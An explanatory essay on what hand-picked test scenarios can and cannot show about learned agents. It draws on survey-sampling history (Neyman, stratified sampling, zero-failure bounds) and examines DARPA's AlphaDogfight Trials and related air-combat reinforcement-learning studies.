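# Testing learned autonomous agents with hand-picked scenarios: what the results can and cannot show

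## What a scenario test measures and what it assumes

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses actions using a rule produced by training or optimisation, not written by hand. This rule, called the agent's policy, takes in what the agent observes at each moment and returns the next action. Neural networks that fly simulated fighter aircraft, steer cars, play video games or carry out tasks on a computer are all learned agents. The policy of such a network is stored in a very large number of numerical weights. Engineers cannot work out from the weights what a simulated aircraft will do when an opponent turns in behind it, so they run the agent and watch.

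A scenario is one test situation, defined by its starting conditions, the behaviour of everyone other than the agent, the surroundings, a time limit and a scoring rule. In a simulated dogfight, a close-range fight between two aircraft, the tester might start two identical jets at 5,000 metres, two kilometres apart and flying towards each other at the same speed. Those positions, speeds and headings are the starting conditions. A fixed program flies the opponent, the sky is clear and the ground is flat. The time limit, called the evaluation horizon, is five minutes. The tester then stops the run and gives the agent 1 if it has shot the opponent down and 0 if it has not.

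The scenario space (all the scenarios that anyone could pose) is usually infinite because positions, speeds and timings vary continuously. Strictly speaking, even moving the opponent one metre to the left creates a different scenario. An evaluation can cover only a finite part of this space, and the full list of scenarios that a team uses in one evaluation is its scenario suite. Experts often write the list. For example, a former fighter pilot might propose a head-on start, two starts with the agent behind its opponent and two with the opponent behind the agent. The team would then rerun those five unchanged for every new version of the software. Scenarios that people choose and fix in advance are called hand-picked, or canned. The main alternative is a randomised scenario set, which a computer draws at random from a stated probability distribution, usually in large numbers.

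### Can, usually, never

Suppose the agent wins four of the five hand-picked dogfights. The team could then make any of three claims, which the five runs support to very different degrees.

One win is enough to show that an agent *can* win a dogfight, however the team chose the scenario, so it is sensible to pick the one most likely to work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call a demonstrated success a lower bound on capability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the agent lacks the capability, because it might have succeeded with a better set-up. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common type of programming error) in a security benchmark. After a project called Naptime built new software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the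 first attempt and all of them when given several. A single win also doesn't show how often the agent could repeat it, because luck plays a part in a dogfight.

The team might say instead that the agent *usually* wins. That is a claim about an average, which depends on the situations included and the weight given to each. Most of the problems with hand-picked suites arise because an overall win rate looks like a "usually" claim even if nobody has thought about the weights.

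Or the team might say that the agent *never* does something terrible, such as flying into the ground. This claim covers every scenario, including the worst one, so a single crash disproves it. No finite number of clean runs can prove it, because infinitely many scenarios remain untested. Running the agent can at most put an upper limit on how often it crashes. To challenge a "never" claim, testers use adversarial search, which means deliberately looking for scenarios or opponents that make the agent fail.

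### The quantity behind "usually"

A definition helps to pin the average down. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $s$ for a scenario and $R_H(\pi, s)$ for the score the agent earns in $s$ when the run stops at horizon $H$. The agent's true competence is then

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[R_H(\pi, s)\right]$$

where $D$ is the operating distribution, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in the place where people will use the agent. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over scenarios in proportion to $D$, and over any chance events inside a run. Opponents are part of the scenario, so $D$ also covers who the agent will meet and how well they fly. One consequence is easy to miss: $J$ belongs to an agent together with a use. The same network has one $J$ for an air force that expects to begin most fights with the upper hand and a lower one for an air force that expects to be ambushed.

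A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose an agent wins 90% of the fights it starts with an advantage, 50% of the even ones and 10% of those it starts at a disadvantage. Two teams test it, and both run and score their tests correctly.

| Kind of start | Agent's win rate | Share of first team's suite | Share of second team's suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 90% | 60% | 10% |
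| Even | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Disadvantaged | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Average over the suite | | 70% | 30% |

The first team's average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 70%. The second team reverses the weights and gets 30%. The first team will report a strong pilot and the second a weak one, though the 40-point difference comes entirely from the choice of starts. Each figure is a correct average over its own list, but it equals $J$ only if the list's mix matches the operating distribution.

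Evaluators of language models face the same ambiguity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates "benchmark accuracy", the score on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", the score over the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider error bar because it must account for which questions happened to be in the test. According to NIST's February 2026 summary of the work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For a dogfight suite, benchmark accuracy corresponds to the win rate on these five starts, and $J$ corresponds to generalized accuracy, provided that the wider universe is the set of situations the agent will operate in.

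### Neyman and the Italian census

In the 1930s, statisticians working with census forms debated whether the average over a hand-picked sample can come with an error bar. The same question arises when the average over a hand-picked suite is used to estimate $J$.

After processing its 1921 census, Italy was about to destroy the original sheets, and two statisticians, Gini and Galvani, had to keep a sample that would represent the country. They calculated that a random draw of 29 of the 214 districts had only about an 8% chance of matching the national mean income as closely as they wanted. So they deliberately chose 29 districts whose combined averages on seven characteristics were close to the national ones. Statisticians call this purposive selection, and in the 1920s their international body treated it as equal to random selection. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the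 Representative Method*, reported that the seven averages agreed well with the national figures, but averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly. The spread of values around the average agreed worse still, even for the seven balanced characteristics.

A dogfight suite can fail in this way. Even if an expert carefully balances the starting conditions on altitude, distance and speed, the suite will still be skewed on anything nobody thought to balance, such as how aggressively the opponent turns. Choosing "typical" starts also hides how much starts vary. Neyman raised this problem about a Bulgarian farm survey, whose organisers hid the differences between villages by favouring those with a mix of farms close to that of their whole region.

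Neyman's central objection is that purposive selection involves no chance and so leaves, in his words, "no room for probabilities, for standard errors, etc." A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary if chance picked the sample again. The accuracy of a purposive estimate rests instead on a hypothesis about how the balanced characteristics relate to the one of interest. The Italian method assumed that this relation was a straight line, but when Neyman plotted district income against birth rate for the whole of Italy, the line was far from straight. He then tried the method on a toy population of nine districts. As he bent the relation further, the method's error on one balanced sample grew from 0 to 2.14, while the error of a simple estimate that used each class's own average stayed at 0.08. The only way to check the hypothesis is to carry out the large survey that the sample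 was meant to replace.

Neyman called a sampling method representative only if its intervals miss the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance, whatever the population looks like. Random sampling meets this standard. Neyman allowed that purposive selection may give perfect results, but he attributed them to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck".

Likewise, the average score from the pilot's five dogfights has no sampling error bar for $J$. The textbook formula $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $n$ the number of scenarios, would still produce a number, but that number would describe a random draw that never took place. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, states this assumption openly, deriving formulas for language-model tests by supposing that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen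 "super-population". *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) gives the old example of a shopper who looks at the top layer of apples to decide whether to buy the container, which works if somebody has mixed the apples but not if the grocer has put the best ones on top.

Running the same scenarios more often does not help much either. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

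$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the agent's expected score on a scenario, which varies between scenarios, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the run-to-run noise within scenario $i$. Repeating every scenario $K$ times divides the noise by $K$ but does not change $\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Suppose the agent's chance of winning is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across scenarios, and the team flies each of five starts 1,000 times. Treating the 5,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The correct figure is about 13 points, and even that assumes the five starts were chosen at random. Using small variations on one start causes a milder form of the same problem. In one reading test, where groups of questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

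A large sample does not make up for bad selection. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed ten million questionnaires to people on lists such as telephone directories and car registrations. It got two million back and forecast that Alf Landon would win the presidency with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 61%. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, attributes much of the error to an upper-class bias in both the sample and the people who replied.

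### When choosing beats drawing

Richard Royall reopened the debate over random selection in 1970, according to *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014), with a paper that took up Neyman's questions and reached the opposite answers. Royall argued that statisticians should build a realistic model of the population, choose the sample that best helps them estimate the model, and use it to predict the rest of the population. He first recommended samples made up largely of the biggest units, but soon retreated to "balanced" samples that resemble the population in miniature, which is roughly what Gini and Galvani had tried to get. Defenders of random sampling replied in 1983 that a departure from Royall's model too small for most checks to detect could badly distort the conclusions. Brewer thinks both sides are partly right. If the model holds, prediction does better,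 and much better when the sample and population are both small. Past some sample size, random sampling does better unless the model is exactly right.

Small samples are a serious problem in testing agents, because flights in a real aircraft are expensive and a team may get only five. If 20% of fights in operation start with an advantage, 50% even and 30% at a disadvantage, five random draws have a 17% chance of including no disadvantaged start and a 33% chance of including no advantaged one. With five random flights, the standard error on a win rate near one half is about 22 percentage points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. An expert who makes sure that each kind of start appears will probably learn more, but the conclusion then depends on the expert's model of which differences between fights matter, and the five flights cannot test that model.

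Choosing scenarios at random also requires a population to draw them from. Kalton lists the requirements for random sampling to deliver its guarantee in full, including a complete list of the population and a known, non-zero chance of selection for every member. Surveys of people also need everyone in the sample to answer, and Kalton says falling response rates are a large part of why random sampling is no longer the undisputed gold standard in many countries. Simulations avoid the problem of non-response, but they still need a list. No list exists of the dogfights in the next war, so someone must write down a probability distribution to stand in for it. This takes the kind of expert judgement that random selection was supposed to replace, but because the distribution is written down, others can dispute it and rerun the test with different numbers.

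### Drawing at random within classes

Neyman recommended combining expert knowledge with chance. Experts divide the population into classes of similar members, called strata, and members are then drawn at random from each stratum. He had advised this for a survey of Polish workers. The organisers divided the country into 113 strata containing 123,383 small districts, and drew 1,621 districts at random. Before any census figures existed to check against, Neyman could calculate, with a 1% chance of being wrong, that errors in tables based on the survey would not exceed 4.5%.

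Applied to the dogfights, the method has three steps. Fix the share $W_h$ that each class $h$ has in the operating distribution. Draw $n_h$ starts at random within each class, run each start once and record the win rate $\hat{p}_h$. Then weight the rates:

$$\hat{J} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{J}) = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat{p}_h(1-\hat{p}_h)}{n_h}}$$

Suppose we use the 20/50/30 operating mix with 100 runs in each class and observe win rates of 90%, 50% and 10%. The estimate is 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 46%, with a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 51%. The two teams that reported 70% and 30% would now agree, even if they kept their unequal numbers of runs per class, because the weights correct for the imbalance.

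How the team divides its 300 runs among the classes affects only the precision of the estimate. Neyman showed that the best allocation gives each class a number of runs proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Evenly matched fights are common and their outcomes are hard to predict, so they get the most runs.

| How the team spends 300 runs | Advantaged / even / disadvantaged | Standard error |
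|---|---|---|
| Random draw, no classes | left to chance | 2.9 points |
| Equal numbers | 100 / 100 / 100 | 2.7 points |
| In proportion to the operating mix | 60 / 150 / 90 | 2.4 points |
| Neyman's allocation | 45 / 188 / 67 | 2.3 points |

The gain in precision is modest. Removing the dependence on the suite's mix of starts matters much more, but it requires random selection within each class and accurate class weights. If the expert chooses the hundred advantaged starts and places the agent close behind a slow opponent in all of them, correct class weights will not fix the estimate. The error bar also doesn't account for errors in the weights. Shifting ten percentage points of weight from disadvantaged to advantaged starts raises the estimate by 8 points, about three standard errors. A team that is unsure of its weights does best to publish the three class rates so that readers can apply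 their own weights.

### Runs without a failure

The formula breaks down when a class shows no failures (or no successes), because it then gives that class a standard error of zero. This is the normal situation in safety testing, where the interesting failures are rare. A different calculation takes over. If a random run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

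$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the $3/n$ shortcut comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 100 clean random runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. For very small $n$, the shortcut is too rough and the exact expression is needed. Five clean runs, even from randomly chosen starts, are compatible with an agent that fails 45% of the time.

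The same calculation can be used to find how many runs are needed to observe a rare failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - 0.0001)$, or 29,956 runs. Ten thousand runs give only a 63% chance. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. The tester draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then weights the results to recover the true rates.

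After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can say that either the failure rate is below 0.1% or something has happened that had at most a 1-in-20 chance. This does not give the probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about how safe the agent is. Arthur Bowley, an English pioneer of survey sampling, wanted a probability of this kind when Neyman presented confidence intervals. According to Brewer, he wondered aloud whether a confidence interval was "a confidence trick".

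The bound also inherits every condition on the draw. Thirty thousand reruns of five canned starts are, for this purpose, five scenarios.

### Three assumptions

A team that quotes a suite's average as the agent's competence is relying on three assumptions, and they can fail separately.

A scenario test assumes that its runs start in the same states as real episodes, with about the same frequencies. In real air combat, both sides have burned fuel during the approach, and one may not have seen the other. A test that starts both jets at equal speed, with each side knowing exactly where the other is, may start from a state that is rare in real fights. The agent's own behavior can also change how often each state occurs. For example, a cautious driver and a reckless one meet different emergencies on the same road.

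The sampling assumption is that the scenarios in the suite represent those the team left out, so the weighted average result is within a stated error of the average over the whole population of scenarios the suite stands for.

*Horizon.* The test assumes that the score when the run stops equals the score the agent would have earned had the scenario run to its natural end, or at least leads to the same conclusion. This assumption can fail. For example, an agent may be positioned behind its opponent when the clock stops but be two minutes from running out of fuel.

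Writing the total error as a sum keeps the assumptions apart. Let $M$ be the average the team observed, and $m$ the average it would get by repeating the same scenarios for ever. Let $D'$ be the population of situations that the suite stands for, $D$ the true operating distribution, and $J_\infty$ the competence scored on end-game outcomes. Then

$$M - J_\infty(D) = \underbrace{(M - m)}_{\text{run noise}} + \underbrace{(m - J_H(D'))}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{(J_H(D') - J_H(D))}_{\text{starting conditions}} + \underbrace{(J_H(D) - J_\infty(D))}_{\text{horizon}}$$

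Repeating each scenario reduces only the error from randomness between runs. Drawing scenarios at random lets a team estimate the error from testing only a sample of them. The test's statistics cannot reveal errors from unrealistic starting conditions or from stopping runs too early. A million random dogfights from an unrealistic generator, each cut off too early, would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A team needs records of real operations to check the starting conditions, and it has to let some runs finish to check the time limit.

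### What hand-picked suites are good for

Estimating $J$ is only one reason to test, and for several of the others a hand-picked suite is the better tool.

The case for hand-picking scenarios is clearest in diagnosis. An engineer who suspects that the agent handles low speed badly can run it from two starts that are identical except for speed and compare the results. A random set will almost never contain such a pair. Neyman noted that when the aim is to learn how one quantity depends on another, deliberately picking widely spread values gives more precision than a random draw. He thought such cases exceptional, but they are common in engineering. For example, someone who wants to know how the win rate falls with starting distance should test at very short and very long range, even if those starts are rare in use.

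A fixed suite is also repeatable. If last month's version pulled out of a certain dive and this month's version hits the ground, the team knows that the software changed and the question did not. And when two versions face the same scenarios, the comparison between them becomes sharper. For average scores $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

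and the covariance is positive whenever the two versions tend to find the same scenarios hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally, since the extra power costs nothing. Suppose an old version wins 30 of 50 scenarios and a new one wins 36. If each had faced its own separate 50, the 12-point gain would have a standard error of about 9.5 points and could easily be luck. If both faced the same 50, and the new version won seven that the old one lost and lost one that the old one won, the standard error falls to about 5.5 points. The gain is then 2.2 standard errors, past the conventional threshold of 1.96.

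Those standard errors assume that the 50 scenarios were originally drawn at random. If experts chose them, the eight changed results are still reliable information about those eight situations, but they don't show whether the new version is better in general. A team can instead draw a set at random once and reuse it for every test, which keeps the repeatability and the pairing and adds a valid error bar. Repeatability and pairing are therefore reasons to keep scenarios fixed more than reasons to hand-pick them.

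Expert choice is hardest to replace when testing rare situations that matter. A thousand random runs have a 90% chance of missing a situation that comes up once in 10,000 runs. An expert who knows about it, perhaps because it once killed a pilot, can write the scenario and get a result the same day. A single failure disproves a claim that the agent never fails. The result should be left out of the average score, because in a suite of fifty scenarios it would count for 2% of the total, 200 times the situation's share of real operations.

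## The AlphaDogfight Trials: five dogfights from even starts

On 20 August 2020, a learned agent fought five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot and shot him down every time. These fights were the finale of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, had started the previous September. The fights resembled the former pilot's list of five in the previous section, except that they all started head-on, with neither aircraft at an advantage.

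### Eight teams and a simulator

DARPA intended the trials as a low-risk first step towards its Air Combat Evolution programme, in which it planned to move combat algorithms from simulation to small drones and then to full-size jets. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. The contest was meant to show whether an AI algorithm could learn to fight within visual range, whether DARPA could attract companies outside the usual circle of defence contractors, and whether a competition would speed up the work. Only the first of these questions is about an agent's abilities, and it is about whether learning to fight this way is possible.

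Eight teams took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Heron, the eventual winner, had just 30 employees (Trevithick, 2020, *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena around JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator with a detailed model of the F-16. The simulation ran much faster than real time, so the agents could practise far more than any pilot could. Benjamin Bell, the lead developer of Heron's agent, told Aviation Week (*DARPA*) that it trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, on at least 4 billion examples.

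APL also supplied opponents of increasing difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. "Rosie" made small, timed changes of height and speed. "Bud" was a finite-state machine, a program that detects which of a few situations it is in and runs a scripted response. One script slows the jet sharply when an enemy closes from behind, so that the enemy overshoots. "AlphaMav" was a neural network that was trained by fighting earlier copies of itself.

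In the first trial, in November 2019, many agents flew into the ground, and others would "just forget about the bad guy altogether", as Colonel Dan Javorsek, the DARPA manager in charge, put it in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot*. By the second trial, in January, pilots could recognise basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard moves of one-on-one combat, in the agents' flying.

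On the first day of the three-day final, the teams fought APL's agents for 20% of their score, and on the second they fought each other for the remaining 80%. According to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020), each pairing on the second day ran through 20 test cases, including offensive and defensive starts. The top four teams went through to a knockout on the third day, which was the part that most people watched. Every knockout fight began with neither side ahead, although the contest as a whole tested a fair range of starts.

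### How an agent scored

The rules come from Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the Lockheed Martin team's paper. The simulated jets had no guns in the ordinary sense. Each had an invisible cone, 2 degrees wide, projecting from its nose and reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet. An opponent inside the cone lost health at a rate that depended on its distance $d$ in feet:

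$$\text{damage per second} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{3000-d}{2500} & 500 \le d \le 3000 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Neither side had to pull a trigger. The rate is 1 unit per second at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet, and 0.04 at 2,900 feet.

A jet lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor pilots call the hard deck. If neither jet had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw, so an agent could avoid defeat by staying out of reach until then. Perspecta's agent ran away from its opponents on the first two days, but with little success, and the team finished last.

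The simulator also gave each agent the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and health, without any sensor noise.

The damage formula strongly favours flying straight at the enemy. Suppose two jets approach nose to nose at a constant closing speed of $v$ feet per second, and one of them holds the other in its cone all the way in. The total damage it does is

$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{v} = \frac{1250}{v}$$

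and three quarters of that comes from the nearer half of the approach. Heron's agent flew accordingly. It turned towards its opponent at once and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, the Center for Public Integrity reported.

### The scores

| Match on the final day | Fights | Kills | Fights with no kill credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin v PhysicsAI (semi-final) | 20 | 13–2 | 5 |
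| Heron v Aurora (semi-final) | 20 | 17–2 | 1 |
| Heron v Lockheed Martin (final) | 20 | 16–4 | 0 |
| Heron v human pilot | 5 | 5–0 | 0 |

Lockheed Martin's agent lost most fights in the final during the first nose-to-nose exchange, which Heron's jet often survived with very little health left. Pope and colleagues found that their agent had scored 7% more hits than Heron's, but from further away, where a hit does less damage. It seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Under the damage formula, breaking off at 800 feet gives up 23% of the damage possible in a perfect head-on pass, which could easily decide fights this close. The team suspected the cause was its decision to multiply both jets' health by ten in training, which gave the agent more practice at shooting but probably taught it to value its next position over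 an immediate kill.

Bell instead pointed to how smoothly the agents flew. Heron's adjusted its controls about 10 times a second and flew smoothly, whereas Lockheed Martin's seemed to adjust them 50 times a second and its nose kept slipping out of line for a fraction of a second. Both explanations concern aim in the first few seconds of a fight. When Lockheed Martin's agent survived those seconds, it could generally gain and keep the better position. A contest that began after the first pass might have been much closer, although Heron had also led on the second day, when the starts were more varied.

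The human pilot, known only by his call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, its advanced school for fighter instructors. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. When the opponent was out of view, an icon pointed towards it, and the display flashed red when he took damage.

Heron's agent won the early fights quickly with head-on shots at the merge, when the jets first passed each other. Banger lasted longer in each round, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Before the last fight, he said that the standard things fighter pilots do weren't working. He then turned hard out of the plane of the fight, at up to nine times the force of gravity, and drew the agent down towards the floor. It made sense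 to test this weakness, because Heron's earlier agents had hit the floor in almost half of their defensive situations. But Heron had spent months before the final training its agent to avoid this. The agent stayed above the floor, got behind him and won.

The whole match took about ten minutes, and no fight reached the time limit. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by the pilot.

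### How much five wins can prove

If the five fights had been random draws from all even-start fights against pilots of this standard, the 5–0 result would establish with 95% confidence only that the agent wins at least about 55% of such fights, because five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 45%, as the previous section showed. This bound is one-sided. The more usual two-sided 95% interval starts at 48%, so it includes the 50% win rate of an agent evenly matched with the pilot.

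*CORE-RL* (2026), which proposes a way to certify learned policies, uses the exact version of this bound. It lists the conditions as independent episodes, each with a randomly drawn starting state, and nothing carried over from one to the next. The AlphaDogfight final did not meet these conditions. The organisers chose the starts, varying the altitude but keeping them neutral, and the same pilot flew all five fights, changing his tactics as he learned. The rules did not allow the agents to learn during the event, so the agent won all five fights against an opponent who was getting better at fighting it, which makes the result more impressive. The result is still very little evidence of how the agent would do against other pilots, because the sample contains only one.

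The five fights also don't show how the agent would perform against a human from uneven starts. In the operating mix from the previous section, 20% of starts are advantaged, 50% even and 30% disadvantaged. If the agent won every even fight, its overall win rate could still be anywhere from 50% to 100%. If it won only 55% of them, its overall rate could be as low as about 27%. Against other computers, in fights that included uneven starts, Heron's agent had 213 kills and 16 deaths, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Those results narrow the range a little if we assume that humans and software are similar opponents.

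The clearest sign that the human test was too small is that Heron's and Lockheed Martin's agents got the same score on it, although Heron's had just beaten Lockheed Martin's 16–4. All the finalists had the chance to fight a graduate of the weapons course, and Lockheed Martin's agent, like Heron's, won 5–0.

A short, easy test can give two agents of different skill the same perfect score. If one agent beats the pilot 80% of the time and another 95%, there is about a 25% chance that both will go 5–0. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 75 fights each, and few pilots would agree to fly that many. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives a similar example, in which one robot policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts at a pancake task and another in 11 of 17. These are too few attempts to rule out that the policies are equally good. With ten times as many attempts at the same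 success rates, the difference would be clear.

The 20 fights of the AI final provide stronger evidence. If the two agents were evenly matched and the fights independent, Heron would score 16–4 or better about 0.6% of the time. The 95% interval for Heron's win rate runs from 56% to 94%. But beating Lockheed Martin's agent does not show that Heron's agent would also do better against people. An agent that beats another may still do worse than it against a third opponent, and Lockheed Martin's team had already found in its own tests that its policies' performance depended on the start and the opponent.

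### What the pilots objected to

Pilots criticised the human match mainly for its starts, the information the agent received, and the head-on gun attacks. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor who used to fly the F-16, told Sandboxx News for *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that pilots often begin training from a standard set-up, but "a real engagement doesn't have those cuffs" and can begin in any direction and at any altitude. The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) went further and predicted that an uneven start, or a fight against two opponents, would probably have ended differently. This is a guess, because the agent had coped with uneven starts against software and nobody in the final tried them against a pilot.

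The objection about information is stronger, because the organisers agree with it. DeMay and colleagues call perfect knowledge of the opponent's state an unrealistic characteristic of the winning agents. Lee said the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the adversary is doing, with pilots watching for tiny changes in how the other jet is banked and pulling. The simulator gave the agent this information, and the icons in Banger's headset were only a partial substitute for it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in the live flights that followed, the agent still received its opponent's data instead of sensing it. By August 2026 an agent in a real F-16 had flown 27 intercepts, a simpler task than a dogfight, using data from an operational sensor, according to Lockheed Martin's announcement *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter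 Intercept* (2026).

The argument over head-on gun attacks is harder to settle. To prevent collisions, US training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid head-on gunshots, so pilots rarely practise them. The Navy commander added that pilots in training usually keep fighting after the first exchange of shots, until one side has clearly won. Banger was therefore used to longer fights, and the contest was usually over at a point where he had been trained to keep fighting. C.W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot, noticed that Banger manoeuvred for a shot from behind and passed up head-on chances.

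Javorsek did not think this made the result unfair. The agents were exploiting limits that pilots accept only because of the risk, and he said this was "exactly what we want" because it showed tactics that people don't explore. He has a point, because an enemy in a real war will not respect American training rules. But the simulation also removed some of the reasons for avoiding the tactic. The commander estimated that a real pilot has about three seconds to shoot in a head-on pass, while working out range and how far ahead of the target to aim, and considered it a low-probability shot. In the contest, an agent only had to point its nose at the target. A real pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the debris, but the simulated fight ended at the kill. A win with almost no health left also counted as much as one with no damage.

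Bell told Sandboxx News that the agent will take a 51% chance of a kill as it enters an even merge. This makes sense when a win counts as much as a loss. An air force flying expensive, crewed jets would want much better odds, although it might accept 51% for a cheap drone. Bell said that Heron could retrain the agent to be more careful, but that would be a different policy from the one that won 5–0.

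Some of the simplifications helped the human. Banger felt none of the strain of a sustained nine-g turn, which would have exhausted him in a real cockpit. But he also lost the noise and physical feedback that pilots use to judge how their jet is flying. The five fights can't show whether these effects helped or hurt him overall.

Javorsek was wary of the simulator. "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed," he said, according to The Next Web, and he wondered whether the agent was exploiting "some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage. More fights in the same simulator could not rule that out, because any such artefact would be present in all of them.

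### Which claims survive

The results easily support the claim that "It is possible to teach an AI algorithm to dogfight." A single win over a competent opponent would have been enough, and the agents had gone from crashing into the ground to beating an expert in nine months. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a robotics laboratory at Duke University, called the event "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. But her complaint, that DARPA had picked a task that was relatively easy to program, was about the choice of task rather than whether the agents had learned it.

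DARPA also wanted to win pilots' respect, and Javorsek said he would count the event a success if it convinced even a couple of them. Banger said it would show "a lack of integrity" to leave the event saying that he didn't trust the AI's fine control and aim. The Navy commander, despite his reservations, was ready to have AI in his cockpit. Their reactions meet Javorsek's criterion, but they don't show that pilots in general trust the system, and a pilot can respect an agent's aim without trusting it with a mission.

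DeMay and colleagues claim in their abstract that AI agents can outperform human experts. The results support that claim only for these fights, with these rules and this information. Javorsek included this condition in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), when he said that the AI had beaten a human pilot consistently "in this limited environment". To show that it would *usually* beat pilots, even in the same simulator, DARPA would have needed many pilots and starts drawn at random from a stated mix.

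On the day of the match, Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". But seven months later, in the conference slides *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) listed as "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. That may turn out to be true, but the AlphaDogfight Trials did not test it, because no pilot in the contest had AI assistance.

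## Fixed start positions in air-combat research: three, fifty and ten thousand

Researchers who train dogfighting agents outside a contest have to write their own tests and decide early on where the two aircraft will start. Of three published studies, one staged three openings, one used a list of 50 starts, and one ran 10,000 episodes from only four starts. The number of runs is therefore a poor guide to how many situations each study covered.

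### Three staged openings

*A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained over three generations to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. The first generation trained against an aircraft that flew straight and level, and each later generation trained against a random mix of that aircraft and the generations before it. An aircraft shoots its enemy down by catching it in a 30-degree cone that extends 3 kilometres from the nose, which is much easier than catching it in the 2-degree cone used in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

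To show how the generations fought, the team plotted flight paths from three openings that favour neither side. In the face-to-face opening, the aircraft close quickly, so the team used it to test how the agent copes with danger. Starting back to back gives both sides time to make decisions, and the team considered this the better test of overall fighting ability. In the last opening, the aircraft fly in opposite directions on parallel paths. The team described this position as common just before a dogfight and used it to test whether the agent can gradually build an advantage.

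These are sensible reasons to examine each opening, but they don't establish that the three together represent air combat. None of the openings shows what the agent does when a fight begins with an enemy behind it.

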